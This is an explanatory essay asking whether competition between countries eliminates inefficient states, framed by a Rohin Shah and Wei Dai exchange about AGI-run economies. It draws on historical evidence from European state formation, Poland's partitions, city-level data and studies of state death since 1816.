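# Does competition between countries remove inefficient states? Conquest, absorption, elections and AI-enabled governments

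## What it would mean for an inefficient state to disappear

Writers on economics and politics often describe countries as competitors, like firms. A firm that wastes labour and capital loses money and eventually closes. A country that does the same is poorer than it could be, but no bankruptcy court can shut it down. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this difficulty in a 2019 discussion under Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Wei Dai had argued that rivalry between countries would push them towards economies run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Shah agreed that military competition would create this pressure. Without it, he asked, "what causes countries with lower economic efficiency to vanish?" Economic efficiency means how much a country produces from its labour, capital and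 resources.

If competition removes inefficient states, and governments that rely on AI for much of their work prove more efficient, then countries would have to hand authority to AI systems or disappear, whatever their citizens wanted. If nothing removes inefficient states, the handover remains a political choice, and it matters a great deal whether voters can still refuse it.

### State, regime and government

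The answer to Shah's question depends on whether "country" means a state, a regime or a government. A state is the political unit that holds a territory and conducts its own foreign policy. A regime is the set of rules by which a state's rulers gain and lose office, such as democracy or one-party rule. A government is the people who hold office at a given time.

In Germany, governments have changed much more often than regimes. Since unification in 1871, Germans have lived under an empire, a republic, the Nazi dictatorship, Allied occupation and, from 1949, democracy in the west and one-party rule in the east. When voters voted out Helmut Kohl's coalition in 1998 after sixteen years, the constitution and the borders stayed the same.

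It is hard to say how many German states have ended in that time. *Zum rechtlichen Fortbestand des „Deutschen Reichs“* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2007), a paper by the German parliament's research service, cites a 1973 ruling in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that the German Reich survived the collapse of 1945. In the court's view, the Federal Republic is the same state as the Reich, on part of its former territory, and no new state came into being in the west. According to the legal scholar Matthias Rossi, East Germany mostly insisted that the Reich had ceased to exist.

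*The Return of Conquest?*, by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022), defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Germany in 1945 seems to meet that definition because the Allies took over its foreign relations, regardless of the court's decision 28 years later. East Germany is an easier case because nobody disputes that it ended. Its one-party regime broke down in the winter of 1989–90, voters replaced its last communist-led government in March 1990, and the state itself ceased to exist on 3 October 1990, when it joined the Federal Republic.

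The claim that competition removes the inefficient can mean three things. Applied to states, it means that badly run ones lose their territory or control of their foreign policy to other states. Applied to regimes, it means that better rules replace wasteful ones inside the same borders. Applied to governments, it means only that people who manage badly lose office. Evidence that recessions cause prime ministers to lose office is therefore not evidence that recessions cause states to lose their independence.

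In dictatorships too, a leader can fall without the regime falling, and a regime can fall without the state disappearing. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz), a data set covering 280 autocratic regimes, distinguishes three outcomes when an autocratic leader loses power: elected leaders take over, someone from the ruling group replaces him and the regime continues, or a different group sets up a new autocracy. About half of all regime changes are from one autocracy to another, so the fall of a bad regime is weak evidence that a better one has replaced it. A regime can also fall without having failed. *Rethinking State and Regime* (Fishman 1990) examines the mid-1970s transitions to democracy in Spain, Portugal and Greece, where all three states survived, and separates regime crises of failure from crises of historical obsolescence.

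### How elimination works among firms

The classic economic statement of the idea that competition produces efficiency without anyone intending it is Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Alchian begins by arguing that a firm facing uncertainty cannot choose the most profitable action, as the textbook firm does. Each action could lead to a range of outcomes, the ranges overlap, and nobody knows in advance which outcome will occur.

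Alchian argued that economists could still make predictions, because in a market firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever the reason for their results. He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only cars still moving are on that road. Their drivers may look wise, but they were lucky. An economist who knew where the petrol was could have predicted the traffic without knowing anything about the drivers.

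The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Suppose every businessman truthfully says that he does not adjust his workforce when wages rise. Firms that already use less labour per unit of capital will then have lower costs than their rivals, and more of them will survive. The average firm will use less labour even though no firm has changed. This is selection by elimination, in which a trait becomes common because units without it disappear and others replace them.

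Alchian attached several qualifications to the argument, and they matter more for states than for firms. One is that survival requires only relative efficiency. As he put it, the fastest runner wins the race even if all the competitors loaf. A group of badly governed states could therefore compete fiercely for centuries and all remain badly governed, as long as no state outside the group was governed better.

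Long survival can also be due to luck rather than merit. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Alchian concluded that we can't infer skill from long survival unless we know how many players started. The same caution applies to inferring the quality of France's or Japan's institutions from the country's age.

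Suppliers can also move the petrol to another road. Stranded drivers then start moving again and the previous winners stall, though nobody has changed route. For states, this is probably the most important qualification. A trait that kept a state alive when its neighbours were looking for land to seize may do little to help it survive once they have stopped.

### Selection by copying

Alchian thought that firms imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common, rather than merely waiting to find out whether they survive. He explained conventional price mark-ups and orthodox accounting ratios this way. Some firms imitate badly and stumble on something better, which others then imitate. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

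In selection by copying, a trait becomes common because units without it adopt it from units that have it. *Social Theory of International Politics* (Wendt 1999) similarly distinguishes natural selection from cultural selection as two separate logics by which states acquire their identities. Elimination changes how many states there are or which ones exist, while copying can transform regimes and policies across a continent even if every state survives. If all the states in a region end up with central banks, one has to check whether the states without central banks disappeared or founded one.

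Copying is usually faster than elimination and much gentler, but it depends on the copier's judgement. Wei Dai recalled in the same discussion that many people in the West favoured central planning while the Soviet economy looked as if it might outperform the market economies. They were responding to that apparent success. Alchian was sceptical of trial and error for a related reason. A near-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks can climb to the top of its own rock, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the heap. When conditions keep changing, nobody can compare the result of one action with what another would have brought. For example, a finance ministry that tries a reform during a world recession can't compare the result with what would have happened without the reform.

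Both kinds of selection need the same ingredients:

- The units have to differ. If every state wastes resources in the same way, competition has nothing to choose between.
- Some loss or gain has to depend on the difference. A state that pays no price for waste, and sees no reward for avoiding it, has no reason to change and nothing to fear.
- The better form has to spread. Under elimination, survivors must take over the place of the losers and run it in their own way. Under copying, the losers must be able to see what worked and to adopt it.

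States plainly differ, so they meet the first requirement. Shah's main objection concerned the second. He saw no feedback loop attached to the thing countries were supposedly competing for, and therefore no reason to expect anything resembling natural selection. The third requirement is less certain than it looks. A failed firm's workers and machines go to employers who can pay for them, but a fallen state's land and people go to whoever won, who may govern them worse than the loser did. There are also only about two hundred states, which is a small population for a process that depends on variety. With so few, a single lucky or unlucky war can outweigh the effect of good administration.

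### What can happen to a badly run state

A state that uses its resources poorly may meet any of five fates. Only two of them end the state.

| Fate | What ends | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | The state | A foreign army takes the territory, and the victor annexes it |
| Absorption | The state | A treaty, vote or act of accession joins it to another state, perhaps under pressure but without conquest |
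| Being emptied of power | Real control, at home or abroad | The flag, the ministries and the embassies remain, but others make the important decisions |
| A new government | The tenure of those in office | Other people take office, sometimes under new rules, inside the same borders |
| No consequence | Nothing | Poor performance continues for years under the same state, regime and rulers |

Conquest is the easiest kind of disappearance to recognise. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and it disappeared from the map for more than a century. Fazal distinguishes such cases from invasions that install a friendlier government. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 to keep it in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, but claimed no Hungarian territory. After invading Cambodia in 1978, Vietnam installed a puppet government and claimed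 little territory beyond some contested islands. The distinction is not exact, because Fazal also counts some occupations as violent state deaths, including those after the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, even though the United States did not want the land.

A state that has lost its power but not its legal status is much harder to identify, because by definition its legal position looks healthy, so United Nations membership can't reveal the loss. After 1956, Hungary kept its borders, but Moscow decided who its allies were. A state can also lose influence without any foreign troops, by becoming too poor for others to need its agreement, which is roughly what Wei Dai expected to happen to countries that fall behind economically. To show that a state has lost its power, one would have to compare what its government wanted with what happened, over many decisions, and find that its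 wishes had stopped making a difference.

The analogy with firms leaves out the last fate in the table. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1965 to 1997 and extracted its resources for his own gain. Fazal argues that he could do this partly because other states respected Zaire's borders, so he did not need a strong army to defend them. She draws on the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argued that fixed borders free the leaders of weak states from worrying about predatory states. Rebels eventually overthrew Mobutu, but the state survived with a new name and the same borders.

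None of these observations shows by itself that inefficiency was the cause. Poland was badly governed in many ways, but it also lay between three stronger monarchies, and Fazal notes that countries between rivals were especially likely to fall. To blame its government, we would want evidence that better-run states in equally dangerous places survived more often. Similarly, a government that loses an election during a slump may have managed the economy badly, or it may just have been in office when the slump began.

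### Efficient, rich, large, strong, popular

Even if states that lose a contest reliably suffer for it, efficiency may have nothing to do with which states lose. An imaginary country of 10 million people who each produce $50,000 a year is five times as productive per person as one of 100 million who each produce $10,000. But the larger country has twice the economy, $1 trillion against $500 billion, so if both spend 5 per cent of it on their armies, the larger one spends twice as much. A war between them might well remove the more productive state.

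The figure of $50,000 also doesn't show whether the small country is efficient. If the money comes from oil that foreign companies pump and sell, its people could be rich while its offices, schools and courts waste most of what they receive. Strength differs from both wealth and efficiency. It depends on how much of a country's output its rulers can collect and turn into weapons, and on whether soldiers will fight for them, so a thrifty, well-administered state with no army is efficient but weak.

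Popularity is even further from efficiency. Voters may reward low prices, a military victory or a pension increase that the treasury cannot afford, and they may remove a competent government because they are tired of it. Shah argued in his exchange with Wei Dai that if voters in inefficient countries simply put in a new government, then countries are really competing on "what pleases voters".

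## Europe from 1000 to 1815: when losing states were conquered

In medieval and early modern Europe, a ruler who could not defend his land was likely to lose some of it. Foreign armies seized territory, and marriages, inheritances and treaties transferred a great deal more, often under the threat of war. Weak states therefore suffered the kind of penalty that Shah could not find among countries at peace. But this penalty falls on inefficient states in particular only if a more productive economy yields more tax revenue, the revenue buys a stronger army, and the army wins or keeps territory.

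### From output to territory

War became much more expensive during this period. *War, Trade, and State Formation* (Spruyt 2007) describes how massed infantry and English longbowmen began to defeat mounted knights in the fourteenth century. A foot soldier cost less to equip than a knight, but rulers needed far more of them and had to pay them, whereas a knight typically owed his lord forty days of service a year. Siege artillery then made old city walls useless, and their replacements were expensive.

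The sociologist Charles Tilly built the best-known theory of European state formation on these changes, and summed it up as "War made the state, and the state made war". He argued that the cost of war pushed rulers to collect more tax and to bypass the local nobles who had collected it for them. War also favoured large states, which used what they had conquered to fight again while smaller ones disappeared. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) cites Tilly's estimate that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

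The best evidence that tax collection helped states survive comes from the Holy Roman Empire, a loose confederation of hundreds of territories in central Europe. In *The Rise of Fiscal Capacity*, Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand (2024) traced which territory ruled each of 2,382 cities in every year from 1400 to 1789. From the sixteenth century, some princes set up a Chamber, a permanent office of trained officials who kept central accounts. Territories with a Chamber were more likely to survive afterwards, and they became larger and more compact.

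Ambitious princes might have been more likely both to found Chambers and to expand. To separate the effect of Chambers from that of ambition, Cantoni and colleagues used the taxes that the empire's assembly demanded at irregular intervals for wars, such as those against the Ottomans. Princes passed these taxes on to their subjects, and a prince with good accounts could keep what he saved in collecting them, so each demand gave him a reason to found a Chamber. Ottoman campaigns did not directly reach any of the territories in the analysis, so the demands changed a prince's finances without changing the danger he faced.

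Princes with Chambers spent more on fortifications and lost fewer cities to attack. They also married their daughters to more powerful princes, so some of the benefit came through diplomacy. A Chamber helped a prince collect more revenue from the economy he already had. The study is therefore strong evidence that revenue protected states, but it provides little evidence about whether productive economies did.

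### The partitions of Poland

Poland–Lithuania was one of the largest states in Europe before 1772, with perhaps 12 to 14 million people. Its output per head was probably low, because its economy depended on grain estates worked by serfs, its towns were weak, and earlier wars had done great damage. But Russia and much of Prussia also relied on serf labour, and both states took part of its territory, so low output alone can't explain why Poland–Lithuania was the one to disappear.

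The link between output and tax was much weaker in Poland than in Prussia. Nobles dominated the Polish parliament, the Sejm, and paid little tax. Under a rule called the *liberum veto*, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. In 1717 the Sejm limited the army to 24,000 men, and the treasury often paid for fewer. By 1772 Prussia had well under half as many people as Poland but an army of more than 150,000 men.

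Poland could not resist when its neighbours demanded land. In the first partition, in 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria took about 30 per cent of Poland's territory and a third of its people. Prussia and Austria got their shares without having to fight a war against Poland. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and all three divided the rest in 1795.

Poland seems to have failed because it could not tax, but its poor institutions were partly a result of its military weakness. Its neighbours helped to keep it unable to tax. In 1768 Russia made Poland accept a treaty that guaranteed the veto and the nobles' privileges.

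The timing also fits poorly with the idea that competition removes states because they are badly run. From 1788 the Sejm taxed noble land and voted for an army of 100,000, and the constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto. Russia invaded the following year. Poland lost most of its land after it had started to fix its worst problems, and partly because its neighbours did not want a stronger Poland.

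The first partition also had a cause outside Poland. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, which alarmed Austria, and dividing Polish land let Russia, Austria and Prussia all gain territory without fighting each other. Reforms fifty years earlier might have saved Poland by making it strong enough to deter an attack. I therefore think the partitions are good evidence that a state without revenue could not defend itself, but weak evidence that an unproductive economy doomed a state.

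### What happened to cities that changed hands

We can't tell from a single case whether land generally moved from worse states to better ones. *Creative Destruction in the European State System* (Schönholzer and Weese, 2022) tests this by following cities as they passed from one state to another. The borders come from a digital atlas with ten maps for every year, which assigns each place to the state that actually controlled it, even if other rulers claimed it. In the atlas, 209 states held at least one city at some point between 1000 and 1850.

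They combined the maps with population estimates for about 2,180 cities at ten dates between 1100 and 1850. About four-fifths of the cities changed hands at least once. In roughly half of the periods in which a city changed hands, its old ruler had regained it by the next population date. These reversals let them separate the damage from a takeover from the effect of living under a different state.

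*The entrepreneurial state* (Works in Progress, 2023), Schönholzer's account for general readers, explains the method with two cities. During the Thirty Years' War, an army under the Swedish king's overall command occupied and sacked part of Prague in 1631, but the Habsburgs recovered it within a year. Prague had the same rulers at the start and end of the century, so its losses relative to undisturbed cities show the damage done by changing hands. France annexed Nancy, the capital of Lorraine, in 1634 and held it for decades, so Nancy's later growth also shows how French rule compared with the previous government's.

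Schönholzer and Weese ran this comparison across the continent as an event study, which lines up cities by the date they changed hands and tracks them before and after. They summarise the results as a temporary loss of about 11 per cent for cities that returned to their old state, and a lasting gain of similar size for cities that ended up under a new one. The event studies give larger figures. Among cities that changed hands in only one or two periods, population fell by about 29 per cent and then recovered. Cities that moved to a new state had a lasting gain of about 24 per cent, not counting the loss caused by the change itself.

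Three findings suggest that conquerors were not simply picking cities that were about to grow. Cities that changed states had previously been growing at about the same rate as others. The gain was similar when at least ten or twenty cities changed states together, which is more likely to reflect a war or treaty than the prospects of any one city. Cities that changed states early in a period had also grown about twice as much by the end of it as cities that changed late.

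The next step was to estimate how good each state was. Labour economists separate the effect of an employer from the effect of a worker by following workers who change jobs. Schönholzer and Weese treated cities as the workers and states as the employers:

log(population) = city + period + ruling state + cost of changing hands + error

The city term covers permanent advantages such as a good harbour, and the period term covers changes across the whole continent. The state term, which is what state quality means here, is the growth or decline that went with a particular state across all the cities it ruled. It can only be estimated because cities moved between states. If Venice had always ruled the same cities, we could not tell good Venetian government from good harbours.

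When a city moved to another state, the new state's quality was on average 8.7 per cent higher. About half of the rise came from improvement over time in the states that ruled cities, and half from better states taking cities from worse ones in the same period. Only the second half, about 3 to 4 per cent per change, is direct evidence that competition moved cities towards better states. The estimates are also imprecise. The 8.7 per cent figure is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level under one way of calculating the error and narrowly misses that level under another.

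The improvement over time appears only if states are weighted by the number of cities or the city population they held. If every state counts equally, there is no upward trend. Better states came to rule more of urban Europe, but the typical state did not improve.

The gains also varied widely between regions. The table shows each region's average change in state quality and average population loss from changes of ruler, both per period.

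| Region | Change in state quality | Population cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Britain and Ireland | +16.2% | 4.1% |
| Northern Europe | +5.5% | 3.2% |
| Central Europe | +3.8% | 7.4% |
| Eastern Europe | +0.6% | 4.5% |
| Western Europe | +0.1% | 4.3% |
| Southern Europe | −0.4% | 7.5% |
| Iberia | −1.1% | 5.2% |

Britain's success doesn't fit neatly into a theory of conquest, because much of its improvement reflects the political changes after William of Orange replaced James II in 1688–89 and the union of England and Scotland in 1707. William did arrive with a foreign army, but the result was a new regime, and the union was an absorption rather than a conquest. When Schönholzer and Weese excluded Britain, they still found that cities tended to move to better states. However, cities in Italy and Spain changed rulers repeatedly with no measurable benefit.

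### Why use city population?

Nobody collected comparable statistics on courts, roads or corruption in medieval Europe, least of all for states that disappeared. Population figures do exist for cities, and they can serve as a rough measure of government quality because a well-run city should attract migrants, lose fewer people to war and disease, and have more births.

Some independent evidence supports the measure. Across 26 states, Schönholzer and Weese found that ten more years of parliamentary sessions per century were associated with about 8 per cent higher state quality. Higher-quality states also tended to collect more tax per person and borrow more cheaply, although these two relationships are statistically significant only when tested together.

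The measure leaves out the countryside, where most Europeans lived. A ruler could enlarge his capital by taxing peasants heavily and spending the money at court. Population also differs from output, since a city can grow while its people become poorer. The atlas excludes overseas territories, so some of what looks like good government in a colonial power may be income from its colonies.

Using any measure of good government to explain who won wars has a deeper problem. Bosshart and Weigand (2025), in *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, used planned troop movements from secret military communications to estimate the effects of the Thirty Years' War. They found that exposure to the war strengthened tax collection and armies but also led to the dismantling of parliaments. If parliaments helped cities grow, the war strengthened states while removing something that had made them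 good places to live.

### Small states that refused to die

*The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2016) maps European states from 1100 to 1790 and finds that the typical state became smaller. It counts as a state any territory that had its own executive, could tax and was not under foreign occupation. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than Malta. The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for that growth. If larger armies won and larger states could pay for larger armies, small states should have disappeared.

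Small states were also more likely to survive. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This pattern did not change noticeably when gunpowder and large armies arrived.

Abramson's explanation is that rich cities could hire soldiers. In the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60 per cent higher than France's, and a rich city could hire an Italian mercenary captain and his men for a season. This contradicts Tilly on size but fits the idea that wealth bought security. It suggests that economic output helped some small commercial states survive quite well without conquering anyone.

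Cederman and colleagues replied using the same border data. They agreed that the number of states fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, but argued that a simple count gives tiny territories too much weight. By their calculation, the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 9 per cent to 23 per cent. They also matched border changes with 346 wars between states and found that Prussia grew mainly through war, while France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting.

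Both sides can be right, because a few great powers took a lot of land while many small states survived. The disagreement matters less for our question than it seems, because even Cederman and colleagues found little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process, and a net fall of 48 states in three centuries is slow. The count also depends on what qualifies as a state. Schönholzer and Weese's atlas requires more real independence from the Holy Roman Emperor, and never shows many more than 50 states with cities at once.

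Spruyt thinks that war only partly decided which kinds of state survived. He points out that harsh selection for a single type is rare even in biology, where odd and less efficient designs survive in niches. Trade also gave kings an advantage, because merchants wanted common weights, reliable coins and written laws, and a king could provide them over a larger area than a local lord.

Recognition also mattered, because rulers preferred to deal with governments like their own, with clear borders and one authority inside them. New states copied that form to be accepted. City leagues fitted badly into this system because many northern cities owed allegiance both to a league and to a nearby lord, and a league could not easily make its members keep a promise. In a military example from Abramson, the Swabian League of southern German cities lost the battle of Döffingen in 1388 despite having more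 men, partly because some forty commissioners had to approve its tactics.

Spruyt also notes that Norman and French kings were building effective administrations in the thirteenth century, before the great changes in warfare. In *Tilly Goes to Church*, Grzymala-Busse (2023) also traces Europe's fragmentation to medieval and religious roots.

States improved by copying one another as well as through conquest, because the threat of losing land gave rulers a reason to learn. According to Works in Progress, parliaments first appeared in Castile in 1126 and spread to Barcelona, France and the rest of western Europe, partly because they helped kings raise money for war. Peter the Great of Russia reorganised his army on western lines after fighting Sweden.

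### The price and the pace

Conquest was a very destructive way to improve government. Ghent, in what is now Belgium, suffered during the Dutch revolt against Spain, when unpaid Spanish troops mutinied at least 45 times and often looted the cities they were supposed to hold. Prague lost more than half of its 100,000 inhabitants over the seventeenth century. The population figures are fifty or a hundred years apart, so losses described as temporary could have lasted for decades.

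Schönholzer and Weese estimate that cities which changed states once or twice had a net gain of up to almost 10 per cent per period. From the third change onwards, the damage caused by the change began to outweigh the benefit of better government. These changes also became more harmful over time, and were most destructive after 1700.

The improvement was also slow. The average city in the data changed its ruling state only 1.3 times over a recorded history of nearly three centuries. If each change brought a gain of 3 to 4 per cent from better states displacing worse ones, the total gain was about 5 per cent. This rough calculation leaves out what states learned from each other, but it indicates how weak the selection was.

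States disappeared fastest at the end of the period, and this had little to do with good government. The Holy Roman Empire still had about three hundred territories in the 1790s, and the German Confederation that replaced it in 1815 had 39 members. Most of the others disappeared after France took the land west of the Rhine. In 1803 the German princes who had lost territory there received bishoprics and free cities elsewhere as compensation. Baden and Württemberg, which France and Russia favoured, received several times what they had lost.

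## Which states have died since 1816

Political scientists have compiled lists of the states that have existed since the Congress of Vienna redrew Europe's borders in 1814–15, with the dates when each began and ended, so they can compare the states that disappeared with those that survived. If competition removes inefficient states, the ones that died should have been run worse than the survivors. Enough states must also have died for their removal to affect how well run the remaining states are as a group.

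### Counting the dead

Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) was the first systematic study of how often states die and why. It defines state death as the loss of control over foreign policy. Unsigned study notes on the article, posted on Knowt under the same title, list four kinds of state death: conquest, long occupation, merger into a federation, and dissolution. To count as a state, a country needed at least half a million people and diplomatic recognition, or a seat in the League of Nations or the United Nations. Student notes are a weak source, but these agree with the article's published summary wherever the two overlap.

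Counting occupations as deaths has odd results. Linda Kinstler notes in the Hebrew essay *איך מדינות מתות* ("How States Die", 2026) that the Dominican Republic has two entries in one such data set because American troops occupied it from 1916 to 1924. The countries that Germany overran in the Second World War also have two. Kinstler remarks that someone who read only the data might think these countries had disappeared, along with their people and land.

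Counts of state deaths since 1816 differ. According to Knowt, the 2004 article counts 50 deaths among 202 states, 35 of them violent. Kinstler takes a higher total from Fazal's 2007 book, *State Death*, in which 66 of 207 states had died by 2000, most of them violently. The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015), counts 50 conquests among 206 states. His 50 therefore seems to be the violent deaths in the newer count, whereas the article's 50 includes peaceful ones. According to the publisher's summary of *State Death*, half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. That is compatible with 66 of 207, because most of the 207 states were founded after 1816 and had less time to die.

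| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 50 of 202 | All deaths in the 2004 article, violent and peaceful |
| 66 of 207 | All deaths up to 2000 in the 2007 book |
| 50 of 206 | States that others conquered, in Sharman's reading |
| 15 of 206 | States that others conquered and that never came back, in Sharman's reading |
| About half | States on the map of 1816 that have since disappeared |

The figure of 15 permanent deaths matters most for selection, because a conquered state that returns a few years later with its old constitution has not been lastingly replaced by a better one. The Netherlands, for example, lost its independence in 1940 and was a parliamentary monarchy again in 1945. Fazal wrote in 2022 that about half of the states that died violently later came back, which would leave about 25 permanent deaths instead of 15. The figures may differ because it is unclear whether some states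 returned. Japan annexed Korea in 1910, and two rival Korean states appeared in 1948, so whether Korea counts as restored depends on how strictly a return is defined.

Fazal estimates that one state died every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, when the world had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as it has now. That is a death rate of about 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a typical state in 1850 had about a one in ten chance of losing its independence within twenty years.

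### Dangerous neighbours and weak armies

Fazal's 2004 article tested what made some states more likely to die than others. It used event-history analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The method follows every state year by year and compares those that died in a given year with those that were alive at the time and could have died. In the version that Knowt describes, each characteristic multiplies a baseline risk:

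risk of death = baseline risk × exp(a·buffer + b·after 1945 + c·allied + d·log power)

According to the notes, buffer states, which lie between two long-standing rivals, had 2.4 times the risk of violent death that other states had, and 3.1 times the risk of death of any kind. After 1945, the risk of violent death fell by about 94 per cent. Alliances and power had no clear effect on violent death, and Fazal calls the link between power and survival "tenuous".

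A buffer state between two rivals is in danger because neither rival can convince the other that it will leave the state alone. Although both might be content to keep the buffer independent, whichever takes it first gains its resources and a better position for the next war, so each has a reason to move before the other. Japan fought China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05, in large part over Korea, and annexed Korea in 1910, even though the Korean government had begun modernising reforms in 1894.

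Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina and survived. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of its central river valley, which gave each some assurance that the other would not occupy it first. Siam also had an able government that reformed its administration, but it still gave up a great deal of outlying territory.

The weak effect of power is a problem for any theory in which competition rewards good government. In earlier centuries, a better treasury helped a prince because it paid for walls and soldiers. If power hardly affects which states die, efficiency can't protect a state much by making it more powerful. But Fazal's index of power combines population, iron and steel, energy use and the size and cost of the armed forces, so it mainly reflects size and doesn't measure efficiency itself. A well-run state might have survived for reasons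 the index misses, such as skilful diplomacy.

The Second World War casts doubt on the idea that conquest removes badly governed states. In 1940 Germany overran Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg within about three months. They were among the richest and best-administered countries in the world. Switzerland and Sweden were also rich and well administered, but they kept their independence, so quality of government can't explain the difference.

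A state's survival also depended partly on whether potential conquerors recognized it as a state. Fazal found that African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with imperial powers died more often than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, and many Indian leaders took these as recognition that they ruled states. But Britain never set up diplomatic missions there, and it later annexed all three.

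### Why conquest of whole states became rare

After 1945, conquest of an entire recognised state almost stopped. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following year.

Fazal's explanation is a norm against conquest, the shared rule that a state may not take another's territory by force. US President Woodrow Wilson argued for mutual guarantees of territory at the end of the First World War, after the United States had finished expanding across North America. Franklin Roosevelt defended the principle less consistently. He opposed Italy's takeover of Ethiopia but was willing to recognise Germany's annexation of Austria if that would limit war in Europe. The United Nations Charter made the rule law in 1945, and newly independent states repeated it when they founded the Arab League and the Organisation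 of African Unity.

Governments have mostly had selfish reasons to follow the norm against conquest. Some want no more land, and others fear punishment or think that stable borders prevent wars that would hurt them too. Fazal also accepts that other things changed at the same time. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous, and trade let countries buy what they had once needed to seize. Because all of this happened within a few years, a drop in state deaths after 1945 isn't enough to tell how much of it the norm caused.

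Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, uses new data on attempts to take territory to challenge the norm's importance. Earlier studies had concluded that conquest fell sharply after 1945 and almost ended after 1975. Altman agrees that attempts to take whole states became rare, but finds that attempts to take parts of states remained much more common than those studies recognised. Before 1945, governments that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area quickly and tried to avoid a war over it, a tactic known as a fait accompli.

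Governments that seize territory also increasingly choose places where a seizure is less likely to start a war, with few inhabitants and no garrison. Seizing a small, lightly defended place can still lead to war. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines, and lost them after a ten-week war. Altman argues that if a norm protected borders as such, small seizures should have declined along with large conquests. They have not, so governments seem to be avoiding war, and large conquests have declined as a result.

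Small seizures of territory do very little to favor efficient states over inefficient ones. A country that loses an empty island keeps its government, its economy and nearly all its people. The new owner gains almost no population or institutions that it could run better. The attacker chooses the island because it is empty, so the loss is weak evidence of how well the rest of the country works.

The choice of which states to count may also distort the result. In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) argues for a wider definition of the state and adds "territorial contenders", groups that control territory without international recognition. In a review of the book, the political scientist Gleditsch gives as examples Somaliland and rebels who can keep a government out of part of its own country. Lemke's data on contenders begin in 1810. Without contenders, the list covers only recognized states, much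 like a study of business failures that covers only companies listed on the stock exchange.

*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (Lemke 2025), a chapter of the book, tests whether deaths fell after 1945 in the developing world. Lemke finds that they fell among the unrecognised contenders but not among recognised states. This is odd because a norm between sovereign states should protect sovereign states first. He attributes the contradiction with the earlier finding to geography, since that finding does not reappear when developed countries are left out.

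That suggests the well-known drop in state deaths depends heavily on Europe, where many states died in the world wars and borders barely changed during the Cold War. It doesn't show that recognised states in Africa or Asia are in as much danger as they were in the nineteenth century. Those regions had few recognised states before 1945, and colonial powers had conquered many others there without ever recognising them, so a comparison of death rates rests on few cases. According to Knowt, Fazal's results held when she left out the state deaths of the Second World War, so that war alone can't account for the drop.

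Lemke's count includes cases in which a contender defeats a government and takes its place. Gleditsch asks why it should not also include cases in which a group without territory does the same. Neither is a state death under Fazal's definition, because the country still makes its own foreign policy under new rulers. Some of the deaths in Lemke's data are therefore changes of government or regime, so his rates are not directly comparable with Fazal's.

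Lemke also finds that states that win conflicts do not survive longer, while Gleditsch reports from the same book that defeat increases the risk of death. Both results can be true, because winning a war may bring new enemies, debts and provinces that are hard to hold. A good army might therefore save a state from a particular defeat without helping it survive longer.

### Weak states that persist

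The clearest evidence that states no longer need to be effective comes from Africa after independence. In *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (1982), Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg distinguished two meanings of statehood. A state has empirical statehood if its government controls its territory and can make its population obey. Juridical statehood is the legal standing that other states grant. In early modern Europe, a ruler usually had to hold his land before others would recognise him. Most African states received recognition at independence, often before their governments could control the countryside.

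Several African states have survived without controlling their territory. Armed factions fought over Chad's capital between 1979 and 1982, and for part of that time no government controlled the country, but Chad kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations. Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 but did not annex the country. Jackson and Rosberg concluded that these states survived because international society recognised them, refused to recognise breakaway regions and helped the governments that held the capital.

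Katanga, a rich copper-mining province, declared independence from the Congo in 1960, and Biafra left Nigeria in 1967. Katanga had foreign officers and, at first, a more orderly administration than the Congo's central government. No country recognised it, and United Nations troops ended its secession in 1963. Outside powers thus preserved the less effective state. They had reason to, since changing Katanga's border by force could have called dozens of other borders into question.

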